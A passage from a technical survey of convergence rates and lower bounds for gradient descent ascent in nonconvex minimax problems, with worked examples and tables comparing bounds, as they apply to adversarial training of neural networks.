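When f is merely concave in δ, a tiny change in θ can move the maximizer across the whole allowed set, so the distance to it is useless as a measure of lag. Lin and colleagues instead track the gap Φ(θ_t) − f(θ_t, δ_t). They assume f is L-Lipschitz in θ, meaning its value changes by at most L times the distance θ moves. One descent step then changes f at any fixed δ by at most η_θL².

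The proof divides the run into blocks of B rounds and compares every perturbation in a block with the maximizer for the θ at the start of that block. Drift in θ contributes about η_θL²B to the average gap in the block. Ascent from a starting distance of up to D contributes about ℓD²/(2B). The best B makes these two terms equal and gives an average gap of order LD√(ℓη_θ).

For ε-stationarity in the Moreau sense, ℓ times this gap must be at most of order ε². That requires a descent step η_θ of order ε⁴/(ℓ³L²D²), so the run takes about Δ/(η_θε²) rounds, which is of order ε⁻⁶. With stochastic gradients the bound is of order ε⁻⁸. A single sample per round is enough because the ascent step also shrinks with ε, which averages the noise over time.

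These bounds also cover problems that are convex in θ, where GDA with fixed steps can fail to converge. Lin and colleagues explain that this does not contradict their theorems, which guarantee only that some iterate θ_t is nearly stationary.

In the 2025 version, Lin and colleagues give a proof of the same rates that they describe as simpler, and they add bounds for nonsmooth f. They motivate these bounds with ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, z), which has a kink at z = 0. The bounds are of order ε⁻⁶ under strong concavity, up to logarithms, and ε⁻⁸ under concavity, with step sizes that vary during the run. Under strong concavity at ε = 0.1, the ε-dependent factor is therefore 10⁶ for nonsmooth f, compared with 10² for smooth f.

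The nonsmooth theorems still assume that f is weakly convex in θ, which permits kinks like |θ| but not −|θ|. A ReLU network can violate this assumption. For a unit max(0, θ) trained to output 1 under squared error, the loss is 1 for negative θ and (1 − θ)² for positive θ. Its slope drops from 0 to −2 at θ = 0, so the loss is not weakly convex.

### What alternating updates change

Boţ and Böhm (2022), in *Alternating proximal-gradient steps for (stochastic) nonconvex-concave minimax problems*, proved rates for alternating GDA in terms of Φ. Their algorithm replaces the projection with a proximal step. For a convex function h and a step size η, the proximal step maps a point v to the w that minimizes

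    h(w) + ‖w − v‖² / (2η)

If h is zero on the allowed set and infinite outside it, this w is the nearest allowed point, so projection is a special case. The same scheme can handle a nonsmooth convex penalty on δ or θ.

Their rates match those of simultaneous GDA. Under strong concavity, the rates are κ²ε⁻² with exact gradients and κ³ε⁻⁴ with stochastic ones. Under concavity, they are ε⁻⁶ and ε⁻⁸, respectively. In the concave case, f must be smooth in δ, but in θ it need only be Lipschitz continuous and weakly convex.

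The tracking argument shows why the order of the updates makes little difference to the bound. In simultaneous GDA, the ascent step first shrinks δ relative to the old maximizer, and the descent step then moves the maximizer. In alternating GDA, the descent step moves the maximizer first, and the ascent step then shrinks δ relative to the new position, so the contraction also applies to the latest movement. This multiplies the movement term by 1 − 1/κ. At κ = 100, the term becomes only 1% smaller, and the descent step size must still be of order 1/(κ²ℓ).

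Yang and colleagues analyse alternating GDA under the weaker PŁ condition, with unrestricted δ. There may then be many maximizers, so their proof measures lag through the loss. It follows the quantity

    V_t = Φ(θ_t) + (1/8) [ Φ(θ_t) − f(θ_t, δ_t) ]

Three inequalities control how V changes in one round with exact gradients:

    Φ(θ_{t+1}) ≤ Φ(θ_t) − (η_θ/2) ‖∇Φ(θ_t)‖² + (η_θ/2) ‖∇_θ f(θ_t, δ_t) − ∇Φ(θ_t)‖²

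    f(θ_{t+1}, δ_t) ≥ f(θ_t, δ_t) − (3η_θ/2) ‖∇_θ f(θ_t, δ_t)‖²

    f(θ_{t+1}, δ_{t+1}) ≥ f(θ_{t+1}, δ_t) + (η_δ/2) ‖∇_δ f(θ_{t+1}, δ_t)‖²

The last line depends on alternation. The ascent step uses the gradient of f(θ_{t+1}, ·), the function it has to increase, so a step size of at most 1/ℓ cannot lower the loss. Simultaneous GDA computes the ascent direction at θ_t, so the same line would contain the inner product of two different gradients, which can be negative. A proof would then need an additional error term for the movement of θ.

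The last step uses the PŁ condition, which implies that the error in the θ-gradient is at most κ‖∇_δ f(θ_t, δ_t)‖. A large error therefore implies a large ascent gradient, and the gain from the ascent step offsets the error if η_θ ≤ η_δ/(68κ²). With equality and no noise, V falls in every round by at least (η_θ/16)‖∇Φ(θ_t)‖². This gives GDA the kind of guaranteed decrease that ordinary gradient descent has and that GDA seemed to lack. The resulting bound is again of order κ²ε⁻², and the same run also finds a stationary pair.

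The smoothness constant for Φ in the appendix comes from Nouiehed and colleagues and is too small. The rate still holds with the correct constant, because a descent step of 1/(68κ²ℓ) is small enough for that constant too.

For noisy gradients, Yang and colleagues shrink both step sizes in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the planned number of rounds. This averages the noise over time, so each round needs only one sample for each player. The total number of samples is of order κ⁴ε⁻⁴. Compared with the single-sample bound of Lin and colleagues, this removes a factor of 1/ε but adds a factor of κ. The κ⁴ arises because the ascent step is about κ² times the descent step and its noise enters the bound squared.

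### An example with a threshold

Take

    f(θ, δ) = −θ²/2 + θδ − δ²/4

with no limit on δ. The maximizer is δ = 2θ, and the worst-case loss is Φ(θ) = θ²/2, with its minimum at θ = 0. For any fixed δ, however, f curves downward in θ, so the descent step pushes θ away from the solution unless δ responds quickly enough. One simultaneous round is

    θ_{t+1} = (1 + η_θ) θ_t − η_θ δ_t
    δ_{t+1} = η_δ θ_t + (1 − η_δ/2) δ_t

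and alternating GDA puts θ_{t+1} in place of θ_t in the second line. Both updates are linear, so their eigenvalues determine whether they converge. The table gives the long-run factor by which the distance from (0, 0) changes per round.

| η_θ | η_δ | ρ | Simultaneous GDA | Alternating GDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.027 | 1.022 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.980 | 0.980 |

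With equal steps of 0.1 both schemes diverge, and with a descent step of 0.01 both converge. If both steps shrink towards zero at a fixed ratio, the iterates follow the differential equations

    dθ/dt = θ − δ        dδ/dt = ρ(θ − δ/2)

These converge exactly when 1 − ρ/2 < 0, or ρ > 2. With small finite steps, simultaneous GDA needs ρ > 2 + η_δ and alternating GDA needs ρ > 2 − η_δ. For an ascent step of η_δ = 0.1, the thresholds are 2.1 and 1.9, so alternation changes the outcome only when ρ is between these values, as in the middle row of the table.

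For this function, ℓ ≈ 1.78, μ = 0.5 and κ ≈ 3.56, and the theorem of Lin and colleagues prescribes far more conservative step sizes, with an ascent step of 0.56, a descent step of 0.0017 and a ratio of about 333. Starting from θ = 1 and δ = 2, simultaneous GDA with these steps takes about 2,700 rounds to bring the gradient of Φ below 0.01, compared with about 200 rounds with steps of 0.01 and 0.1.

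With the constants from the proof above, the bound is about 7.4 million rounds. Most of the difference comes from averaging. The squared gradients over the whole run add up to about 293, so their average falls below 0.01² only after 2.9 million rounds. The bound is within a factor of three of that number, but the average is a poor guide to when the gradient first becomes small.

### Smoothed-AGDA

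Yang and colleagues obtain a better dependence on κ by adding an anchor z, a slowly moving copy of θ. Jiawei Zhang and co-authors had introduced this method, Smoothed-AGDA, in 2020 for nonconvex-concave problems. Each round pulls θ towards the anchor, updates δ as before, and then moves the anchor a little towards θ:

    θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η_θ [ ∇_θ f(θ_t, δ_t) + p(θ_t − z_t) ]
    δ_{t+1} = δ_t + η_δ ∇_δ f(θ_{t+1}, δ_t)
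    z_{t+1} = z_t + β(θ_{t+1} − z_t)

The analysis uses p = 2ℓ. While z stays fixed, the first two lines are alternating GDA on the function f(θ, δ) + ℓ‖θ − z‖². The added term makes this function ℓ-strongly convex in θ, so the descent steps no longer move θ away from the solution, and the step sizes for θ and δ can be of the same order. The theorem takes η_θ = 1/(3ℓ) and η_δ = 1/(144ℓ), so the ascent step size is the smaller of the two.

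For a fixed anchor z, the θ that solves this auxiliary problem is the minimizer w* in the definition of the Moreau envelope of Φ with λ = 1/(2ℓ). The envelope's gradient at z is 2ℓ(z − w*), so when θ is close to w*, moving z by β(θ − z) is approximately a gradient descent step on the envelope with step size β/(2ℓ).

The smoothness constant of the envelope is of order ℓ and, unlike that of Φ, does not grow with κ. The solution w* also moves at most twice as far as the anchor, whereas in plain GDA the maximizer can move κ times as far as θ. One factor of κ remains because the auxiliary problem takes about κ rounds to solve, which limits how fast the anchor can move, so the theorem sets β proportional to 1/κ. The anchor then descends with a step of order 1/(κℓ) instead of 1/(κ²ℓ), and the number of rounds falls to order κε⁻².

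Smoothed-AGDA first finds a stationary pair, which the conversion from the previous section turns into a stationary point of Φ. With exact gradients, the conversion adds negligible computation. With noisy gradients, finding the pair takes on the order of κ²ε⁻⁴ gradient evaluations and the conversion takes κ⁵ε⁻², up to logarithmic factors. Yang and colleagues call the conversion's share negligible once ε is below about κ^(−3/2), which is 0.001 at κ = 100.

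### Where alternation provably helps

The proofs that alternating updates are faster assume that the function is strongly convex in θ and strongly concave in δ. Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed in 2021 that alternating GDA needs on the order of κ log(1/ε) rounds when it starts close to the solution, compared with κ² log(1/ε) for simultaneous GDA. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, removed the restriction on the starting point. When the condition numbers for both players equal κ, their upper bound for alternating GDA is of order κ^(3/2), up to logarithmic factors. This is below their lower bound of order κ² for simultaneous GDA, so the advantage cannot be an artefact of a loose analysis.

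Neither result covers adversarial training, where the loss is not convex in the network's weights. Nor does either cover the small quadratic above, which is concave in θ even though its Φ is convex. For NC-SC problems, the worst-case upper bounds for the two schemes have the same order, which leaves open whether alternation is faster on typical problems.

### The bounds side by side

The next table gives the leading terms, without constants or logarithms. The values in parentheses are for κ = 100 and ε = 0.1, with all other quantities, including ℓ, Δ, D, L and σ, set to 1.

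| Method | Assumption on f in δ | Result | Exact gradients | Stochastic gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA, Lin and colleagues | Strongly concave | Stationary for Φ | κ²ε⁻² (10⁶) | κ³ε⁻⁴ (10¹⁰) in large batches; κ³ε⁻⁵ (10¹¹) with single samples |
| Alternating proximal GDA, Boţ and Böhm | Strongly concave | Stationary for Φ | κ²ε⁻² (10⁶) | κ³ε⁻⁴ (10¹⁰) |
| Alternating GDA, Yang and colleagues | PŁ, no constraint | Stationary for Φ and as a pair | κ²ε⁻² (10⁶) | κ⁴ε⁻⁴ (10¹²) |
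| Smoothed-AGDA, Yang and colleagues | PŁ, no constraint | Stationary pair | κε⁻² (10⁴) | κ²ε⁻⁴ (10⁸) |
| Smoothed-AGDA with conversion, Yang and colleagues | PŁ, no constraint | Stationary for Φ | κε⁻² (10⁴) | κ²ε⁻⁴ + κ⁵ε⁻² (10¹²) |
| Simultaneous GDA, Lin and colleagues; alternating GDA, Boţ and Böhm | Concave | Stationary for the Moreau envelope | ε⁻⁶ (10⁶) | ε⁻⁸ (10⁸) |

With exact gradients, Smoothed-AGDA improves on GDA's bound by a factor of κ, from 10⁶ to 10⁴. With noise, its bound for finding a stationary pair is 10⁸, compared with 10¹² for stochastic alternating GDA. It loses this advantage for finding a stationary point of Φ, because the conversion term alone is 10¹². The advantage returns at smaller tolerances, and at ε = 0.001 the bounds for Φ are of order 10²⁰ for alternating GDA and 10¹⁶ for Smoothed-AGDA.

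The dropped constants are large enough to affect these comparisons. In the theorem for alternating GDA, the coefficient of ℓκ²Δ is 1,088, which raises 10⁶ to about 10⁹. The theorem for Smoothed-AGDA sets β = 1/(230,400κ), so the anchor descends with a step of only about 1/(460,800κℓ). At κ = 100, that step size suggests several billion rounds, which would cancel the gain. Yang and colleagues used much larger β in their experiments (0.5 and 0.9), so the advantage in κ is best read as describing how the bounds grow.

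Strong concavity also helps little when it is weak. The bound κ²ε⁻² exceeds the concave bound ε⁻⁶ when κ > 1/ε² (100 at ε = 0.1). However, the concave bound guarantees stationarity only in the weaker Moreau sense.

Multi-step ascent needs about as many gradient computations in total as GDA. Solving each inner problem almost exactly allows a descent step size of order 1/(κℓ), so about κε⁻² descent steps suffice. Each one needs about κ log(1/ε) ascent steps, so the total is again κ²ε⁻² up to logarithms, as Lin and colleagues list for such methods. At κ = 100 and ε = 0.1, multi-step ascent updates the network about 10⁴ times, compared with 10⁶ for GDA. More elaborate algorithms do better in theory. Catalyst-EG, which Yang and colleagues include in their comparison, uses three nested loops and needs only about √κ ε⁻² gradient computations under strong concavity, or 10³ for the same values.

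Later work has mostly addressed gradient noise. Variance-reduced methods correct each new gradient estimate with earlier ones, which requires the stronger assumption that the individual samples' gradients are smooth on average. *Enhanced Adaptive Gradient Algorithms for Nonconvex-PL Minimax Optimization* (Huang, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) combines this correction with momentum, a running average of past gradients. Under the PŁ condition, its method uses one sample per round and needs order ε⁻³ samples in total, up to logarithmic factors.

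*High-Probability Complexity Guarantees for Nonconvex Minimax Problems* (Laguel, Syed and colleagues, 2024) strengthens the guarantee for Smoothed-AGDA. The earlier stochastic theorems bound an expected value, which allows occasional bad runs. Laguel and colleagues show that when large errors in the gradient estimates are sufficiently rare, the method succeeds with probability at least 1 − q, and the complexity bound grows only with log(1/q). Reducing the failure probability from 1% to 0.01% therefore doubles one term of the bound and leaves the leading κ²ε⁻⁴ term unchanged.

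## Lower bounds and examples where the method fails

With exact gradients, GDA finds an ε-stationary point of Φ within about κ²ε⁻² rounds. Lower bounds limit how much a better proof or a better algorithm could reduce this number. Some apply to every *first-order method*, meaning any algorithm that uses only the values and gradients of f at points it selects. Others apply only to GDA. If GDA's lower bound exceeds another method's upper bound, GDA is slower in the worst case, even with the best tuning.

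### Functions that reveal one variable at a time

Lower-bound proofs for first-order methods use functions whose variables come to light one after another. A small example for ordinary minimization, starting from θ = 0, is

    h(θ) = (1 − θ₁)² + (θ₁ − θ₂)² + (θ₂ − θ₃)²

At the start, only the partial derivative in θ₁ is nonzero, so a gradient step changes only θ₁. After that step, the partial derivative in θ₂ is also nonzero, and after the next, so is the one in θ₃. With d variables, it takes d gradient evaluations to move the last one. If the gradient norm also stays above ε until then, finding a point where it is at most ε takes at least d evaluations.

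Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) built such a chain for NC-SC problems in *The Complexity of Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*. In their function, a coordinate of δ multiplies each difference between neighbouring coordinates of θ. Once θ₁ has moved, the coordinate of δ that multiplies θ₁ − θ₂ has a nonzero gradient, but θ₂ has one only after that coordinate of δ has moved too. The only other term in δ is −(μ/2)‖δ‖², so f is μ-strongly concave in δ. Maximizing over δ leaves a chain in θ with curvature of order κℓ instead of ℓ, so the bound depends on κ.

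A longer chain takes more steps to cross, but it also starts further above its minimum. Suppose we scale the function so that ∇Φ has norm at least ε until the end of a chain with d links. The paper's estimates then give

    Φ(0) − min Φ ≤ (ε²/ℓ)(3,200 + 6,400 d/√κ)

This gap may not exceed Δ, so d can be of order √κ ℓΔε⁻². Because of the constants, the guaranteed number of gradient evaluations is much smaller than this expression. At κ = 100 the theorem applies only if ε² ≤ ℓΔ/6,400, so ε = 0.1 requires ℓΔ to be at least 64. At ℓΔ = 64 the expression equals 64,000, while the chain has five links and takes about ten gradient evaluations to cross. The bound describes how the number of evaluations grows as ε shrinks and κ rises, but it is a poor estimate of the length of any particular run.

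*Complexity Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Min-Max Optimization* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2021) proved the same √κ ε⁻² lower bound a few weeks later, using a different function. Its theorem covers methods that change a coordinate only after an earlier gradient was nonzero in that coordinate, which includes both GDA schemes. Catalyst-EG, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues introduced alongside their lower bound, matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. The rate is therefore essentially the best possible for NC-SC problems with exact gradients.

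### The cost of weaker assumptions and noise

Replacing strong concavity with the PŁ condition makes the problem harder for every deterministic first-order method. *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex–PŁ Minimax Optimization* (Pan and Li, 2026) proves a lower bound of order κℓΔε⁻², which is 10⁴ at the same values. The bound holds when κ exceeds a fixed constant and ε² is below a fixed fraction of ℓΔ.

The function used for the lower bound has about ℓΔ/ε² links, and each link contains an inner chain of N coordinates of δ that a method must cross before it reaches the next coordinate of θ. The PŁ constant of an inner chain shrinks like 1/N, so N can be of order κ. Under strong concavity, accelerated methods would need only about √κ steps per inner problem, but no such speed-up is possible for PŁ functions. The proof also covers deterministic methods that try directions the gradients have not yet revealed,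 because the coordinate axes can be rotated for each method so that these steps make no progress. Smoothed-AGDA's rate of κε⁻² is therefore optimal for PŁ problems with exact gradients.

Noise further slows the discovery of a chain. In the stochastic construction of Li, Tian and colleagues, the next coordinate appears in the gradient estimate only with probability p, so finding it takes 1/p evaluations on average. To keep the estimate unbiased, that coordinate must be scaled by 1/p when it appears, so the variance limit σ² prevents p from being arbitrarily small. Their bound contains the term κ^(1/3)ℓΔσ²ε⁻⁴, which is about 46,000 for σ = 1.

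Zhang, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*, raised the factor κ^(1/3) to κ for sufficiently small ε. They start from a function H that is hard to minimize with noisy gradients, and they evaluate it at the adversary's variable:

    f(θ, δ) = αH(βδ) − (ν/2)‖δ − γθ‖²

Here α, β, γ and ν are positive constants. The second term couples δ to γθ and has enough curvature to make f strongly concave in δ, even though H is not concave. If ∇Φ is small at θ, then ∇H is small at βγθ, so solving the min-max problem is at least as hard as finding a stationary point of H. The resulting rate, κℓΔσ²ε⁻⁴, has the same dependence on κ and ε as the best known upper bounds.

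Zhang, Wu and Yang cite lower bounds that Wu and co-authors proved in 2026 for functions that are concave but not strongly concave in δ. These bounds use stationarity in the Moreau sense. The table compares the lower bounds with the upper bounds for GDA at κ = 100 and ε = 0.1, with all other quantities set to 1.

| f in δ | Gradients | Lower bound for first-order methods | Upper bound for GDA |
|---|---|---|---|
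| Strongly concave | Exact | √κ ε⁻² (10³) | κ²ε⁻² (10⁶) |
| Strongly concave | Noisy | κε⁻⁴ (10⁶) | κ³ε⁻⁴ (10¹⁰) |
| PŁ | Exact | κε⁻² (10⁴) | κ²ε⁻² (10⁶) |
| Concave | Exact | ε⁻³ (10³) | ε⁻⁶ (10⁶) |
| Concave | Noisy | ε⁻⁶ (10⁶) | ε⁻⁸ (10⁸) |

These gaps could mean that GDA is slow or that its analysis is loose. Determining which requires lower bounds for GDA itself.

### The step-size ratio under strong concavity

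The theorem of Lin and colleagues uses a step-size ratio ρ of order κ². Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022), in *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, showed that near a solution a ratio of order κ is both necessary and sufficient. Their test function is

    f(θ, δ) = −(ℓ/2)θ² + ℓθδ − (μ/2)δ²

with Φ(θ) = (ℓ/2)(κ − 1)θ², which has its minimum at θ = 0. For ℓ = 1 and μ = ½ this is the threshold example of the previous section. (Li, Farnia and colleagues bound each block of second derivatives separately, so they count that example as ℓ = 1 and κ = 2.) The condition ρ > 2 for very small steps in that example becomes ρ > κ for general ℓ and μ.

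By the theorem, simultaneous GDA fails for every choice of step size when the step-size ratio is κ or less. Alternating updates barely change this. With an ascent step of 1/(4ℓ) and κ = 100, a direct calculation gives a threshold ratio for this function of 124.75 for simultaneous GDA and 99.75 for alternating GDA.

Near any solution where f curves strictly downward in δ and Φ curves strictly upward in θ, a ratio of ρ = 2κ is enough for the distance to the solution to shrink geometrically. The bound on the number of rounds is proportional to ρ, so it is smaller by a factor of order κ than with a ratio of order κ².

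This guarantee holds only for runs that start close enough to such a solution. For arbitrary starting points in NC-SC problems, a ratio above κ is still necessary, since a method that converges from everywhere also converges from nearby. Lin and colleagues showed that a ratio of order κ² is sufficient, which leaves a gap of a factor of κ between the necessary and sufficient ratios. Li, Farnia and colleagues found similar thresholds in experiments on several non-quadratic functions, which suggests that ratios smaller than κ² may be enough but does not prove it for the whole NC-SC class.

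### A cycle under the PŁ condition

For PŁ problems, a preprint from October 2026 closes the corresponding gap. Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, considers GDA with a fixed ratio ρ and ascent steps that someone sets before the run and never increases. Even with the best such choice, both update orders need at least order

    κ²ℓΔε⁻² + κ⁴ℓΔσ²ε⁻⁴

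rounds in the worst case, provided that κ exceeds a fixed constant and ε² is small relative to ℓΔ. At the usual values the two terms are 10⁶ and 10¹². They match the known upper bounds for GDA, so its analysis was not loose. Smoothed-AGDA has smaller upper bounds for small ε, so GDA is provably suboptimal on this class.

The proof uses different functions for small and large ratios. For ratios below a constant multiple of κ², Ha constructs a problem on which GDA circles the solution forever. The construction starts from a two-dimensional θ and a two-dimensional adversary variable a:

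    f(θ, a) = √2 θ·a

With equal, very small steps, GDA moves in circles on this function, but Φ is infinite for every θ except zero. Subtracting ‖a‖² gives a finite worst-case loss, Φ(θ) = ‖θ‖²/2, but it also damps the motion, and GDA converges. Ha then adds a second two-dimensional adversary variable b and a penalty that keeps the motion going:

    f(θ, a, b) = √2 θ·a − ‖a‖² − ½‖R(a, b)‖²

For every a, some b makes R(a, b) = 0. The adversary can always avoid the penalty, so Φ is still ‖θ‖²/2. The design of R makes GDA follow this path:

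    θ = (cos t, sin t)
    a = (sin t, −cos t)/√2
    b = (cos t, sin t)/√2

The best reply to θ has a = θ/√2, in the same direction as θ. On the path, a stays a quarter turn behind θ. At t = 0, for example, θ is (1, 0), the best a is (0.71, 0), and the actual a is (0, −0.71). The descent direction for θ is then −√2a = (0, 1), which is at a right angle to θ, so θ moves around the minimum without getting closer.

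The first two terms of f push a in the direction (1.41, 1.41), which on their own would soon align a with θ. The penalty adds (−0.71, −1.41). The sum is (0.71, 0), exactly the velocity that moves a around its circle at the same pace as θ. b also moves, and R never reaches zero.

The function nevertheless satisfies the PŁ condition. In the coordinates (√2a, R(a, b)), the shortfall Φ − f is half the squared distance to the point (θ, 0), so the inner problem is a concave quadratic after a change of coordinates. Ha chooses R so that the inverse of this change has bounded derivatives, which keeps the gradient from vanishing anywhere below the maximum. Gradient ascent would reach the maximum if θ were fixed, but θ changes as the algorithm runs.

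If f were strongly concave in (a, b), this cycle could not exist. Since f is linear in θ, it would be convex in θ and strongly concave in δ, so GDA with very small equal steps would keep approaching the saddle point.

To extend the cycle to larger step-size ratios, Ha stretches δ by a factor of √ρ relative to θ. GDA with ratio ρ on the stretched function makes the same moves as GDA with equal step sizes on the original. Stretching reduces the curvature in δ by a factor of √ρ relative to the coupling between θ and δ, so κ grows in proportion to √ρ. For a given κ, the cycle therefore exists for all ratios up to order κ².

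The cycle attracts nearby paths, so GDA with small enough steps stays close to it. If the first steps are too large, an extra adversary variable holds θ in place until they shrink, and GDA then enters the cycle. In the finished example, θ has two coordinates and δ has five. The squared gradient norm is at least a constant times ℓΔ at every iterate, even with exact gradients and although Φ is a quadratic with a single minimum. This failure is stronger than in the example of Li, Farnia and colleagues, where θ is a single number and can come close to zero each time it changes sign.

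### How inner noise becomes a lasting outer error

The descent step is η_δ/ρ, so θ moves slowly when ρ is larger than order κ². Ascent steps of 8/ℓ or more make GDA unstable on a simple quadratic, so the descent step can be at most about 8/(ρℓ). Suppose Φ falls by Δ along a straight stretch of slope ε. The stretch has length Δ/ε and each round covers at most 8ε/(ρℓ), so crossing takes at least ρℓΔ/(8ε²) rounds. With ρ of order κ², this gives the first term of Ha's bound.

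The second term comes from noise in the ascent steps. Ha first replaces the noise with a fixed shift, c, in a small function where θ, a and b are single numbers:

    f(θ, a, b) = ℓθa − (ℓ/2κ)[ a² + (a + b + c)² ]

The inner maximizer is a = κθ and b = −κθ − c. The variable b cancels the shift, so Φ(θ) = ℓκθ²/2 does not depend on c. But GDA does not reach this maximizer immediately. If all three variables start at zero, the ascent steps first make a and b negative. While a is negative, the descent steps move θ above zero, away from the minimum of Φ. Later b approaches −c and a returns towards zero, but by then θ has moved by about κc/ρ.

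This error takes of order κ/ℓ in accumulated ascent steps to form and of order ρ/(ℓκ) to remove, which is longer by a factor of ρ/κ². For example, take ℓ = 1, κ = 100, ρ = 10⁶, ascent steps of size 1 and c = 1. Within about 90 rounds, a falls to −0.27. After about 1,000 rounds, θ peaks at 0.00009, where the gradient of Φ is 0.009. That gradient then takes roughly 6,800 rounds to fall by half.

In the full construction, every round has its own copy of these variables, plus an adversary variable s that converts a random error into a shift. If the ascent step in that round has size η, a gradient error of ±σ moves s from 0 to ±ησ. The shift is

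    c = √κ ησ sin²( πs/(2ησ) )

Both signs produce the same shift, √κ ησ, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel. The slope of c is zero at both values of s, so later steps do not move s back. The factor √κ amplifies the error about as much as ℓ-smoothness permits.

Each shift produces a gradient of order ℓκ^(5/2)ησ/ρ in Φ, which lasts for at least about ρ/(ℓκη) rounds. Let S be the sum of the ascent steps over T rounds. Over the whole run, the average squared gradient of Φ has two contributions:

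    from the noise:               of order κ⁴ℓσ²S/(ρT)
    from the straight stretch:    of order ρΔ/S

Larger steps help θ cross the straight stretch but increase the effect of noise, while a larger ratio hinders the crossing but reduces the effect of noise. The product of the two contributions is κ⁴ℓΔσ²/T for every choice of S and ρ, so the larger contribution is at least the square root of this product. Reducing the larger contribution to ε² takes order κ⁴ℓΔσ²ε⁻⁴ rounds, which is the second term in Ha's bound.

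### The scope of the GDA lower bound

Ha's theorem does not cover ratios that change during the run, step sizes that rise and fall, or negative step sizes, and Ha notes that unusual schedules might improve GDA. It also excludes adaptive optimizers such as Adam and multi-step ascent, the scheme closest to ordinary adversarial training. It treats the adversary's variables as unconstrained. The preprint is very new, and Ha discloses using generative AI to develop the constructions and check proof strategies, so the longer proofs need independent checking.

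The theorem does not by itself prove that GDA is suboptimal for NC-SC problems, because it applies to the larger PŁ class. Ha's cycle requires a function that is not strongly concave. The noisy function is not strongly concave either, because every value of s has a matching b that attains the maximum, so the maximizer is not unique. With c fixed, however, the small function above is strongly concave in (a, b), so slow recovery from a disturbance can also occur in NC-SC problems. The conversion of noise into a large, permanent shift does depend on the PŁ condition.

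Together, the exact-gradient argument and the example of Li, Farnia and colleagues do give a weaker bound for NC-SC problems. The straight stretch doesn't involve δ, and Ha's quadratic for oversized ascent steps is strongly concave, so simultaneous GDA with a fixed ratio and steps of this kind needs order ρℓΔε⁻² rounds on NC-SC problems too. Since ρ must exceed κ, this is at least order κℓΔε⁻². At κ = 100 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 10⁴, compared with 10³ for the best first-order methods and 10⁶ in the upper bound for GDA. With exact gradients, GDA is therefore slower than the best methods by at least a factor of order √κ, but these arguments don't determine where its true rate lies between κ and κ².

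### Hardness without structure in δ

If f is smooth but otherwise arbitrary in both variables, the known results are far more pessimistic. They concern approximately stationary pairs, at which neither player has an allowed move that improves its outcome by more than ε to first order:

    −∇_θ f(θ, δ)·(θ′ − θ) ≤ ε    and    ∇_δ f(θ, δ)·(δ′ − δ) ≤ ε

for all allowed θ′ and δ′. This is a weak requirement. Take f(θ, δ) = θδ + δ² with both variables between −1 and 1. The pair (0, 0) is stationary, although δ = 0 is the least damaging reply to θ = 0. It gives a loss of 0, while the worst-case loss is 1.

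Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2021 that finding such a pair can take a number of queries exponential in the dimension or in 1/ε, where a query returns the value or gradient of f at one point. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni et al., 2026) explains that this proof needs joint constraints, under which the allowed values of δ depend on θ. The 2021 result holds even when f is concave in δ, a case that first-order methods solve in polynomially many queries when each variable has its own constraint. The 2021 theorem does not apply to adversarial training, which has separate constraints because the perturbation radius r does not depend on the network's weights.

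Two results from 2026 remove this restriction. Bernasconi and Castiglioni showed that finding an approximately stationary pair under separate constraints is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm, such as computing a Nash equilibrium. The hardness is conditional on some PPAD problems having no polynomial-time algorithm, and it applies when the algorithm has a full description of f.

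Bernasconi and colleagues then proved an unconditional lower bound for algorithms that can only query f and its gradient. When θ and δ each range over a d-dimensional cube, finding an approximately stationary pair can take exponentially many queries in d, even if ε shrinks only polynomially with d and the algorithm has unlimited computation between queries. By comparison, projected gradient descent finds an approximate stationary point of an ordinary constrained minimization problem in order ε⁻² queries.

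These theorems rule out an efficient method that finds stationary pairs for every smooth f, so any such guarantee for adversarial training has to assume more about the loss than smoothness. None of them directly concerns stationary points of Φ. In the example θδ + δ², the worst-case loss is 1 + |θ|, which is smallest at θ = 0. The worst perturbations there are δ = 1 and δ = −1, where the θ-gradient is 1 and −1, so neither forms a stationary pair with θ = 0. The theorems also don't show that training an actual network takes exponentially long, because their hard functions encode specially designed circuits.

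## Proofs that make the adversary's problem strongly concave

Some convergence proofs for adversarial training keep the hard limit r and assume that the loss is strongly concave inside it, an assumption that the next section tests. Others change the adversary so that strong concavity holds by construction, either by penalizing it for the distance it moves each image or by letting it choose only among mixtures of a few ready-made attacks. Their theorems therefore apply to a different adversary from the one in the original objective, and the change gives up some protection.

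### Charging the adversary for distance

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the hard limit with a penalty. For an image x with label y, their adversary solves

    φ_γ(θ; x, y) = max over δ of [ L(θ, x + δ, y) − γ c(δ) ]

where c(δ) is the cost of the perturbation and γ is the penalty weight. Their experiments use c(δ) = ‖δ‖², the squared Euclidean length of δ. Training minimizes F_γ(θ), the average of φ_γ over the training images. Nothing caps the size of δ, but beyond some point a larger perturbation costs more than it adds to the loss.

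The penalty comes from *distributionally robust optimization*, in which the adversary alters the whole data distribution. Let Q₀ put equal weight on each of the n training images, and let Q be the altered distribution. The Wasserstein distance W(Q, Q₀) is the smallest average cost of transporting Q₀ into Q, where moving an image by δ costs c(δ) and changing its label costs infinity. The adversary may choose any Q within a budget τ, so it can move one image a long way if it leaves the others alone. A duality theorem connects this problem to the penalty:

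    max over Q with W(Q, Q₀) ≤ τ of E_Q[L]  =  min over γ ≥ 0 of [ γτ + F_γ(θ) ]

It is easy to see that the left side cannot exceed the right. If Q is within the budget, then γ(τ − W(Q, Q₀)) is not negative, so

    E_Q[L]  ≤  γτ + E_Q[L] − γ W(Q, Q₀)  ≤  γτ + F_γ(θ)

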